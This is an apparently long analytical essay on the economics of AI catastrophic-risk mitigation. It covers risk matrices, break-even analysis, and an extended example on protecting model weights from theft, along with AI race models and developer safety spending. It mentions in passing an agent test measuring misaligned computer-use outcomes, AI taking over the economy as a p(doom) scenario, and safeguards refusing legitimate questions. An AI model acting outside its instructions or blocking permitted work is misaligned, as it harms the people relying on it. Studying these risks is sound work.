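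The workshop can still be useful. If the developer's head of security rates the theft red and the finance director rates it green, a good chairperson will ask why. The two may find that they agree about the company's defences but disagree about how many capable groups would attempt a theft. A dated form with both opinions and the name of whoever accepts the risk would also be better than postponing measure B every autumn without recording a decision.

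The defence is weaker when people who weren't in the room read the form. If it shows only a yellow cell, they miss the discussion that made the exercise worthwhile. The managers could have had the same discussion about the three steps of the theft without multiplying any scores. A matrix is more useful if the form records the full range of ratings, from 5 to 15, and the reasons for the lowest and highest.

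### Repairs for severe risks

Several changes to the method can stop a low or uncertain likelihood from hiding a catastrophe. One is to rank risks by severity first, as car engineers now do to some extent in failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a part could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They used to multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. Krisper objects that better detection could greatly reduce this number without making the hazard smaller.

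The number could also rank a nuisance above a danger. Suppose a brake failure scores 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which gives 210. A sticking window that scores 5, 7 and 7 gets 245 and ranks higher. In 2019, a joint handbook from the US and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced the number with a table of action priorities, which gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. Under this table, the brake failure gets high priority and the window gets medium. But even the most severe failure gets low priority if its occurrence score is 1.

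A developer could go further and sort its risks by severity first, using likelihood only to break ties. The theft would then rank above fraud whichever expert was right. But any trillion-dollar disaster that someone could describe would also go to the top of the list, however far-fetched it was. The ranking would also depend heavily on estimates of severity, and Cox warns that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain.

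Another fix is to rate an unknown likelihood as high until someone produces evidence that it is lower. VMIA, the state insurer in Victoria, Australia, suggests something similar. Its example scale rates an event "almost certain" if all the controls against it are weak or missing, and "likely" if most of them are weak. The developer can inspect its own defences much more easily than it can count potential thieves. But the state of its defences does not show how many people would attack them, so this method can overstate the risk from weaknesses that few would exploit.

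Treating unknown likelihoods as high gives teams a reason to gather evidence, because they need it to get a rating lowered. But if the developer put every unknown likelihood in the top band, the theft and every other unmeasured catastrophe would score 25, and the matrix could no longer rank them. A more moderate option is to use the highest estimate that an expert can defend. The theft would then have a likelihood of 1 in 100 and a score of 15, which is still red.

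A developer can also decide to act on any risk in the top severity row, whatever its likelihood. In the example, this rule would cover any possible harm above $10 billion, so nobody could get the theft rated green by choosing an optimistic estimate of its likelihood.

Such a row breaks Cox's weak consistency by design. A 1 in 100,000 chance of $20 billion in harm would trigger action with an expected loss of $200,000 a year, while an even chance of losing $8 million, with an expected loss of $4 million, would stay green. This inconsistency is reasonable if people trust low probability estimates for catastrophes least. The rule must also specify the action required. A requirement to mitigate at any price could commit the developer to measure B and every similar measure without anyone checking whether it could afford them. Requiring the directors either to fund a mitigation or to sign a statement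 accepting the risk would be easier to apply but would not guarantee any protection.

### A severity scale for society

The top row works only if its definition includes harm to outsiders. Barrett and colleagues proposed a five-level impact scale that includes such harm, which they adapted from NIST's guide to assessing information security risks so that organisations could fit it into their existing procedures. A "high" impact is a severe or catastrophic effect on the organisation, individuals, other organisations or society, and a "very high" impact is several such effects.

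They also listed features of an AI system that could lead to a catastrophe for society:

- failures that could strike several essential services at once;
- small harms or biases that could add up across a large population;
- many possible high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one;
- an ability to help improve the most advanced AI systems;
- badly specified goals, such as a short-term measure that stands in for the outcome people want.

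Assessors can check for these features without estimating a probability. Barrett and colleagues told organisations not to concentrate only on the most likely scenarios, and not to ignore a scenario because they cannot yet measure its likelihood or consequences. They also recommended reassessing risks at each stage of a system's life and deciding beforehand which events, such as a sudden advance in AI capabilities, should prompt a new assessment.

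Barrett and colleagues' scale would give the theft one of the top two ratings, but a major financial loss for one company and a national catastrophe can both count as "high". To separate them, a developer would need to add numerical thresholds, which Barrett and colleagues allow.

Official guidance contains parts of this approach. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, includes a provision on tracking risks that are hard to assess with current techniques. However, Barrett and colleagues thought NIST had discussed catastrophic risks as a challenge more than it had given detailed guidance on them.

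The UK toolkit of 2026 likewise asks teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely they seem, and its risk categories include the safety of critical infrastructure. But its impact table has no column for society as a whole, so a team that identified a national catastrophe could not rate it above a 25-hour outage.

### Why a red cell cannot set a budget

Even a perfect ranking of risks would not show how much to spend on each one. Setting a budget requires knowing how much harm each measure would prevent and what it would cost, and a cell in a risk matrix contains neither figure.

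Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that organisations use a matrix to reassess a risk after adding a control, to demonstrate that the control works. This can be misleading, as it is for measure B, which halves the chance of theft. If that chance is 1 in 100 a year, measure B prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. But 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 fall in the same likelihood band, so the rating stays at 15 and the measure appears to achieve nothing. If the chance is 1 in 900, measure B prevents about $560 million of expected harm a year, about a ninth as much, but it looks more effective because the theft moves from red to yellow.

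None of these repairs takes the cost of protection into account. Ranking by severity, assuming a high likelihood, or adding a top row that triggers action may move the theft into a red cell, but they do so whether protection costs $4 million or $400 million. A small loss in a green cell may still be worth preventing if the remedy is cheap.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is more favourable to scoring, which it says can also rank actions by how well they reduce risk. Scoring might help the developer compare two security measures aimed at the same theft, but the ranking would not show whether the best measure was worth its price. Scores also can't be added together. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, warns that users cannot treat any particular number of low risks as equal to a medium one.

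Cox concluded that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories. Krisper recommends replacing the categories with ranges of actual values and simulating the possible losses. In the theft example, this would preserve the experts' full range of estimates instead of reducing it to a colour, but the managers would still need a way to decide what to do when the answer depends on which expert is right.

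## Calculating how much to spend when the probability is unknown

The developer's managers must decide whether to adopt measure B, the $400 million plan to protect the model weights. Experts put the yearly chance of theft anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Even without knowing the true figure, the managers can work out how high it would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost.

### The break-even probability

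Measure B halves the chance of a theft that would do $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm it prevents each year is $500 billion multiplied by the annual chance of theft without it. Dividing the measure's $400 million cost by $500 billion gives a break-even chance of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 a year. If the chance is higher than that, the measure saves society more than it costs. The developer's owners would bear at most a tenth of the harm, so they break even only if the chance is at least 1 in 125 a year.

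The same calculation works for other unknowns, such as how effective the measure must be. If everyone accepted a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, the measure would have to cut the risk by at least 40%. At 1 in 100, a cut of 4% would be enough.

Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends break-even analysis to government agencies that cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. His example in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) is a US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and could price only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. Sunstein puts the gap at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead because of benefits it had not priced. The cameras would protect very young children, some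 of whom are run over and killed by their own parents, and would make parking easier. Break-even analysis narrows disagreement about the rule to whether those benefits are worth at least $200 million.

Sunstein suggests three ways to make the answer less arbitrary. An agency can look for upper and lower bounds, compare the case with one that already has an accepted value, or state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the cost.

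Bounds on the probability would be enough to decide whether to buy measure B if it were much cheaper or much more expensive. At $4 million a year, it would be worth buying on every expert's estimate, and at $6 billion, it would not be worth buying on any of them. At $400 million, the break-even point falls inside the experts' range, so the managers can only state the condition under which the measure is worth buying. They can make that condition more specific by considering each step of the theft separately. Suppose a capable group tries every year and security tests show that it would succeed 1 time in 30. Measure B then breaks even if a successful thief has a 1 in 42 chance of going on to do $1 trillion of harm. An intelligence analyst may have a view on that chance, even without a view on the overall probability.

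Managers can also average the experts' estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. For a decision about expected losses, the ordinary average is the right one, provided that the experts really are equally credible. Suppose four such experts put the yearly chance of theft at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The measure's benefit is then $5 million, $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion, which averages about $1.4 billion and easily justifies the cost. But 90% of that average comes from the most pessimistic estimate. Without it, the average falls to $185 million, less than half the cost. Using the geometric mean of the four probabilities, about 1 in 3,200, gives a benefit of only $158 million.

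### The value of a statistical life

So far the example has assumed $1 trillion of harm. If much of that harm is deaths, estimating it requires converting lives into dollars. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks, not from a price on any particular person's life. Sunstein gives a figure of $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If 100,000 people each paid $90, they would spend $9 million in total and could expect to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million.

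US agencies now commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, based partly on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Sunstein warns that this evidence is noisy, because a car worker may not know how dangerous the factory is or may have taken the job for other reasons.

At that value, $1 trillion of harm is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and measure B has to prevent 40 expected deaths a year to break even.

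The $10 million figure applies to small risks spread over many people. It leaves out the additional harm of 100,000 people dying in a single disaster, such as the collapse of hospitals or public order, so a developer that uses it for a catastrophe should treat the result as a low estimate.

### Jones's estimate for a whole country

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to calculate how much the United States should spend to stop AI from killing everyone. He models a typical person who cares about nobody else and divides income between consumption and protection. In the model, after about a decade, AI either causes human extinction or the danger passes. The person should spend on protection until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

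Jones's quick estimate multiplies three numbers:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The value of life is 180 because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. These values suggest spending at least 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output.

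The full model allows for diminishing returns. In its baseline, the chance of extinction is 1%, spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how this result changes when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP a year |
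|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Differences in how well spending works change the best amount most when spending works poorly. If spending could remove at most 10% of the risk, the best amount would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The best amount is also zero if spending a year's GDP would remove only 10% of the removable risk, or if the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Very effective spending also lowers the best amount somewhat, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

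Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that he could not say what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

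The larger percentages look doubtful given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes two thirds of the removable risk. But Jones values removing all of it at only 0.6 years of GDP, so the benefit is about 0.4 years, a quarter of the cost. The model appears to compare the whole benefit with one year's spending instead of ten. Counting all ten years would cut the quick estimate to about 0.18% of GDP a year and the baseline to zero. Spending would then be worthwhile in the baseline only if a year's GDP removed more than about 80% of the removable risk.

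The case for large spending therefore depends more on effectiveness than Jones's table suggests, and nobody has data on what spending a year's GDP would achieve. The first few billion dollars might also work far better than his formula allows, for instance if they paid for obvious precautions that developers had skipped. A developer's managers need to know what spending $400 million on security would do, so his estimate gives them little help with measure B.

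### How much risk would be worth taking

Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks how much extinction risk would be acceptable in return for the wealth AI might bring. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently strips it of control.

The paper compares two futures from the viewpoint of a planner who wants the best for everyone. In one, humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over running the economy, which either kills everyone at once or brings growth of 30% a year forever. Under the paper's preferred assumptions, the planner should accept the second future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

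The calculation behind that figure uses a 3% annual discount rate on future welfare and a risk aversion of 1.5. Risk aversion here describes how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At 1.5, each doubling adds about 30% less than the one before, so even endless growth brings a limited gain, and the planner has little reason to risk human survival for it.

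The tolerable risk is about 45% with a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% with 1.5, and about 0.001% with 2. The highest figure is almost 40,000 times the lowest, although Growiec and Prettner consider all three levels of risk aversion reasonable. Growth matters much less. If AI brought growth of 5% instead of 30%, the tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 would fall only to 0.11%. Growiec and Prettner urge caution, because economists usually estimate risk aversion from individuals' choices about money, and nobody knows whether those estimates describe how humanity should treat its own extinction.

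They also calculate that, even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to completely remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is the most that safety could be worth. It doesn't show that any available measure would provide that safety, and the planner would still be right to refuse a measure that doesn't work.

For the developer, 0.28% would at best be a limit on the total risk from a technology. A government could use that limit to decide whether to allow the technology at all, but it would not show whether measure B was worth $400 million.

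### The Gordon–Loeb limit

Companies that protect computer systems have a rule of thumb for how much to spend on security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found that to protect a set of information, a company should generally spend no more than about 37% of the expected loss from a breach. For a database with an expected loss of $1 million a year, the limit is about $370,000 a year.

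The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and let r be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar prevents. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then ln(r)/r. If r is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. The share peaks at 37% when r is about 2.7, then falls to 23% when r is 10 and 5% when r is 100, because very effective protection needs little money.

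Gordon and Loeb assumed a company that cares only about its average loss, and proved the limit of 37% of the expected loss for two families of curves relating spending to risk. Other researchers later constructed curves for which the best amount is higher. A defence that achieves nothing until it is nearly complete, such as a fence, may need more than 37%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies the Gordon-Loeb model to controls on what AI agents may do.

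The limit is only as precise as the expected loss used to calculate it. For the theft of the developer's weights, the expected harm to everyone is between $10 million and $10 billion a year, so the limit is between $3.7 million and $3.7 billion.

Applying the formula still leaves a wide range of possible budgets. Suppose the developer could buy any amount of measure B, and each $400 million spent on it halved the remaining risk. The best budget would be about $1.6 billion a year if the chance of theft were 1 in 100, about $320 million if it were 1 in 1,000, and nothing if it were 1 in 10,000.

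### When the worst cases dominate the calculation

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that it may be infinite for some catastrophes. His argument depends on how quickly harms become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster 100 times less likely. The expected annual losses are $1 billion for the first disaster, $100 million for the next and $10 million for the one after that. However far the list continues, the total stays just above $1.1 billion. If each tenfold increase instead makes a disaster only five times less likely, the expected losses are $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and so on, and the total grows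 without limit. Statisticians say the second pattern has a fat tail.

Weitzman thought that scientists' uncertainty about the climate had a fat tail, because they have no experience of extreme warming that would let them rule out the worst outcomes. He also assumed that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, so losses that bring consumption close to zero count for far more than their dollar value. Together, these assumptions imply that society should pay almost any price today to avoid a small chance of ruin. Weitzman did not take this literally and accepted that analysts would have to put some limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, but he showed that the answer could then depend mainly on the limit they chose.

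William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and people's dread of very low consumption has no limit. People with such dread would pay any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of extinction. Societies don't behave like that, for example when they decide how much to spend on tracking asteroids. Nordhaus also argued that governments could respond to bad news about the climate before the worst happened.

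The last reply is weaker for stolen model weights, because nobody can recall a copy once a thief has it. But the first reply applies fully to the example. Raising the harm from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, would make measure B worth $500 million a year even at the lowest estimate of 1 in 100,000. A manager who wanted the measure approved could reach that figure just by describing a worse disaster, without any new evidence about thieves.

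Every other team could do the same. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a term Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger persuades the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can make up for the doubt by promising more. Growiec and Prettner's model produces a similar result if people do not discount the future. A future in which humanity never dies out then has infinite value, so any reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs any finite cost. A finance department could not use the model to choose between two safety measures that reduce this chance, since both would be worth an infinite amount.

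One answer is to limit the harm that counts. Jones counts only the lives of people alive today, and in his model the best amount to spend is zero when the chance of extinction is as low as 0.1%. Another is to ignore probabilities below a threshold, such as one in a billion. But a team could get above the threshold by merging several scenarios into one, and a critic could dismiss a real danger by splitting it into scenarios that each fall below it. A third is to demand evidence for each step of a scenario before giving the scenario a probability. This suits the theft best, because security staff can test at least some of the steps.

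The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to every rare disaster. Measure B breaks even if the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,250 a year, which is several times an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident. People don't usually consider wearing a seat belt against that smaller risk a case of Pascal's mugging.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The managers may conclude that they cannot trust any single probability estimate. They then face deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Several decision rules can be used without probabilities because they require only a list of possible cases.

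The most cautious rule is to choose the option that does best in the worst case. If the chance of theft is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion a year without measure B. With the measure, expected harm plus cost is $5.4 billion. The rule therefore favours the measure, as it would at any price below $5 billion. It gives no weight to the possibility that the money is wasted.

Minimax regret does take waste into account. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice available in the same case. The managers work out the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option for which it is smallest:

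1. If the chance of theft is 1 in 100,000, the measure costs $400 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Funding it causes a regret of $395 million, and refusing causes none.
2. If the chance is 1 in 100, the measure prevents $5 billion of expected harm for $400 million. Refusing it causes a regret of $4.6 billion, and funding it causes none.
3. The worst regret is $395 million if the managers fund the measure and $4.6 billion if they refuse, so they should fund it.

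The result depends on which estimates the managers include, so it is less decisive than it looks. In the table, the lowest estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 and only the highest changes.

| Highest estimate admitted | Worst regret if funded | Worst regret if refused | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $395 million | $4.6 billion | Fund |
| 1 in 500 | $395 million | $600 million | Fund |
| 1 in 1,000 | $395 million | $100 million | Refuse |

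The choice changes at about 1 in 630. With only two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as averaging the highest and lowest benefits, so the managers in effect give each extreme a 50% chance. The number of experts who hold the highest estimate makes no difference, so people who want the measure funded have a reason to find a more alarmed expert, and opponents have a reason to exclude one.

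Managers who use the rule should therefore decide who may submit an estimate, and what evidence an estimate needs, before they see the results. They should also show how the choice changes when they drop the highest and lowest figures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a fuller version of this check, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run each option through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it to fail less often. For measure B, that might mean starting with the cheapest protections and deciding in advance which signs of danger would trigger the rest.

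### When to pay for better measurement first

The value of better information can also be calculated. Information is valuable only if it might change the decision, and it is worth at most the losses from the mistakes it would prevent.

Averaged across the four equally credible experts' estimates, measure B prevents about $1.4 billion of expected harm a year, so the managers should fund it if they have to decide now. A study that showed which expert was right would save them from wasting $395 million a year if the chance of theft were 1 in 100,000, and $350 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Each of these cases has a probability of one quarter, so the study would be worth about $186 million for every year the decision lasts.

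This does not mean that the study should come first. Suppose it takes a year and the managers are planning for ten. Leaving aside the price of the study and any discounting, they have three options:

- Fund the measure for all ten years without a study, for an expected net benefit of $9.9 billion.
- Wait a year for the study and then fund the measure only if it is worthwhile, for $10.6 billion.
- Fund the measure now, run the study alongside it and cancel the measure if the study goes against it, for $11.6 billion.

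Waiting for the study is better than funding measure B without one, but funding the measure while the study runs is better still. This works only if the developer can cancel the measure. If measure B required a ten-year contract or a building that nobody else would buy, the managers should wait for the study.

The managers should also study a measure first when current estimates suggest it isn't worth its cost. Without the most pessimistic expert's estimate, the average benefit is $185 million, so the managers should not fund measure B yet. A perfect study would have a one in three chance of showing that measure B was worth $100 million a year more than its cost, so the study would be worth up to about $33 million a year. It would be sensible to commission a study for less than that instead of putting off measure B every autumn without one.

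Real studies are imperfect, so the managers should check beforehand whether any likely result could settle the argument. Suppose they pay a team to try to steal the weights. The experts already put the chance of a successful copy at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 per serious attempt. If they still disagree about the other steps, they would all consider the measure too expensive only if the test showed a chance below 1 in 125, and would all agree to fund it only if the test showed a chance above 4 in 5. A result within the range they expect would not end the dispute, though it might still shift the average estimate.

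Evidence on two steps could settle whether measure B is worth its $400 million cost. If the test showed a 1 in 10 chance of a successful copy and intelligence reports showed that capable groups would almost certainly try each year, the overall likelihood would be at least 1 in 1,000, and the measure would be worth its cost under every remaining estimate. If the chance of a successful copy were 1 in 100 and serious attempts happened in only one year in ten, the likelihood would be at most 1 in 10,000, and society would do better to spend the money on something else.

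## Mitigations that cost the developer more than they return

Even if the experts agreed on the chance of theft, the developer's owners could still lose money on a measure that benefited society far more than it cost. Economists give three reasons a company would turn down such a measure: most of the harm falls on other people, bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, and rivals gain from any time and money it gives up.

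### Harm to outsiders and the limit set by bankruptcy

Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a decision and so is left out of the decider's accounts. If the law didn't require the developer to compensate anyone for a theft, its owners would lose only trade secrets and customers. If those were worth $10 billion, Measure B would pay for itself only if the chance of theft were at least 8% a year, eight times the highest expert estimate.

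Making the developer pay for the harm gives it a reason to reduce the risk, but a weaker one if the harm could exceed its assets. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court awards against it. In Shavell's model, someone whose activity might injure others chooses how much to spend on care. If they would have to pay for all the harm, they keep spending until another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. If their assets are smaller than the harm, they stop sooner, because they wouldn't pay for harm beyond those assets.

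The table applies this to measure B.

| What the owners count | Loss from a theft | Chance of theft at which measure B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Their own trade secrets and customers | $10 billion | 8% a year |
| Everything the developer is worth | $100 billion | 0.8% a year |
| All the harm to others | $1 trillion | 0.08% a year |

Liability moves the developer from the first row to the second, but it cannot move the developer to the third. If the chance of theft is between 0.08% and 0.8%, measure B benefits society but loses the owners money. Many reasonable estimates fall in that range. For example, the four equally credible experts' estimates average about 0.28%, and at that chance measure B would save the owners at most $140 million a year, which is less than it costs.

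The cap also affects which mitigations a company prefers. Suppose an emergency plan to warn hospitals and power companies would cut the harm from a theft from $1 trillion to $300 billion. If a theft occurred, the plan would spare other people $700 billion in harm but save the owners nothing, since either amount would ruin them. Smaller companies have even less reason to take care. A start-up worth $1 billion that held equally dangerous weights would profit from measure B only if the chance of theft were above 80% a year.

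A high share price does not remove the problem, because much of a company's market value would vanish after a catastrophe and victims would have to claim against what was left. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It also owed about $450 billion under seven-to-ten-year cloud computing contracts, most of which it cannot cancel. In a bankruptcy, the cloud suppliers would generally compete with the victims for the same money.

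### What competition adds

Competition makes a precaution more expensive for the company that takes it. At the highest expert estimate, measure B saves the owners $500 million a year, which is $100 million more than it costs. But the engineers who work on it might otherwise have worked on a new model, and a rival that finishes sooner will win some customers. If the developer lost more than $100 million a year in profit this way, the owners would lose money by funding measure B even at the highest estimate. Society loses much less, because the customers still get a model and the rival earns the profit.

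*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

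The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner earns $100 billion if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every firm $1 trillion, whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $1 trillion, or minus $120 billion, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected loss of $200 billion, so it does better by trying to win.

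In this example, the firms would lose from the disaster themselves and still race. Making them bear more of the harm would therefore not stop them unless it also changed what they expected their rivals to do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious publicly funded competitor can each help in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

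Other models give more hopeful results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms that share the same risk of disaster decide how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low, but do not race if it is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because neither can tell whether the other is holding back.

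Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The data did not support the preregistered comparison between high and low risk, nor a role for participants' own attitudes to risk. A laboratory game differs greatly from a company with a board and a legal department, but the results suggest that a developer's position in the race may affect its choices more than the size of the danger does.

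In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that no AI company wants to slow down first, because waiting even a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI wrote this concern into its safety framework in 2025, adding a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026).

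### Which mitigations customers reward

Some people in the industry think competition can also make AI safer, an effect Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He sees a similar effect among customers and the media. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners exists, but thinks the Race to the Top counteracts it.

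A recent case supports him in part. After Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators get only the access each evaluation needs, which is less than Altman had promised. Anthropic's example was enough to get OpenAI to start the practice, but not to give evaluators the same access as employees.

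In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the hiring evidence is as strong as it looks. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention a safety practice because they think they should, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters. The larger objection is that a company must stay near the front to get others to follow its example, and staying there also speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

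Customers are most likely to reward a mitigation if its absence would hurt them and they can tell whether it works. The table applies these two tests to several measures.

| Mitigation | Who suffers without it | Can customers tell if it works? | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI agents within their instructions | Mainly the customer | Yes, in daily use | Strong |
| Preventing leaks of customers' data | The customer | Partly, through audits | Strong |
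| Admitting independent evaluators | Mainly the public | Partly, through published reports | Some, through reputation |
| Protecting weights from a foreign state | Mainly the public | Hardly at all | Weak |
| Refusing help with biological weapons | The public | Mostly when it blocks a harmless question | Weak or negative |
| Delaying a training run | The public | Hardly at all | Weak or negative |

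OpenAI's Astra model is an example from the first row. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra. A business that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to pay for that improvement. But that business gets no particular benefit from a safeguard against biological weapons, and its chemists may resent one that refuses legitimate questions.

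Parts of measure B, such as tighter controls on employees' access, would also protect customers' data. If this brought in $100 million a year of extra profit, the net cost to the owners would fall to $300 million, and they would break even at a 0.6% chance of theft instead of 0.8%. If the chance were only 0.1%, the extra profit would have to exceed $350 million a year for the owners to want the measure. Customers' demand for safety is therefore a good reason to expect reliable products, but not to expect enough protection against rare catastrophes.

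### What developers spend

If attracting customers and recruits gave developers enough reason to fund all the safety that society needed, figures on safety spending would matter less. The available figures cover staff, computing power and time, and most come from the developers themselves.

The main outside count of AI safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist commissioned the count after the companies declined to provide their own figures, and published the results in March 2026.

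OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection is fair because the count relied on public profiles, and an engineer who secures a data centre may not mention safety in theirs. But the search also included temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, so it could have overcounted in places. The 3% is best read as a rough figure for early 2026, before several companies moved people to safety work.

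According to an August 2026 OpenAI figure reported by Constantin, the company's new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, not to the company's total computing cost. If that work used a quarter of the company's computing power, the monitoring would add only 5% to the total. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers, so the owners bear it unless the monitoring also prevents losses of their own.

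That month, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the test results for Astra. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down.

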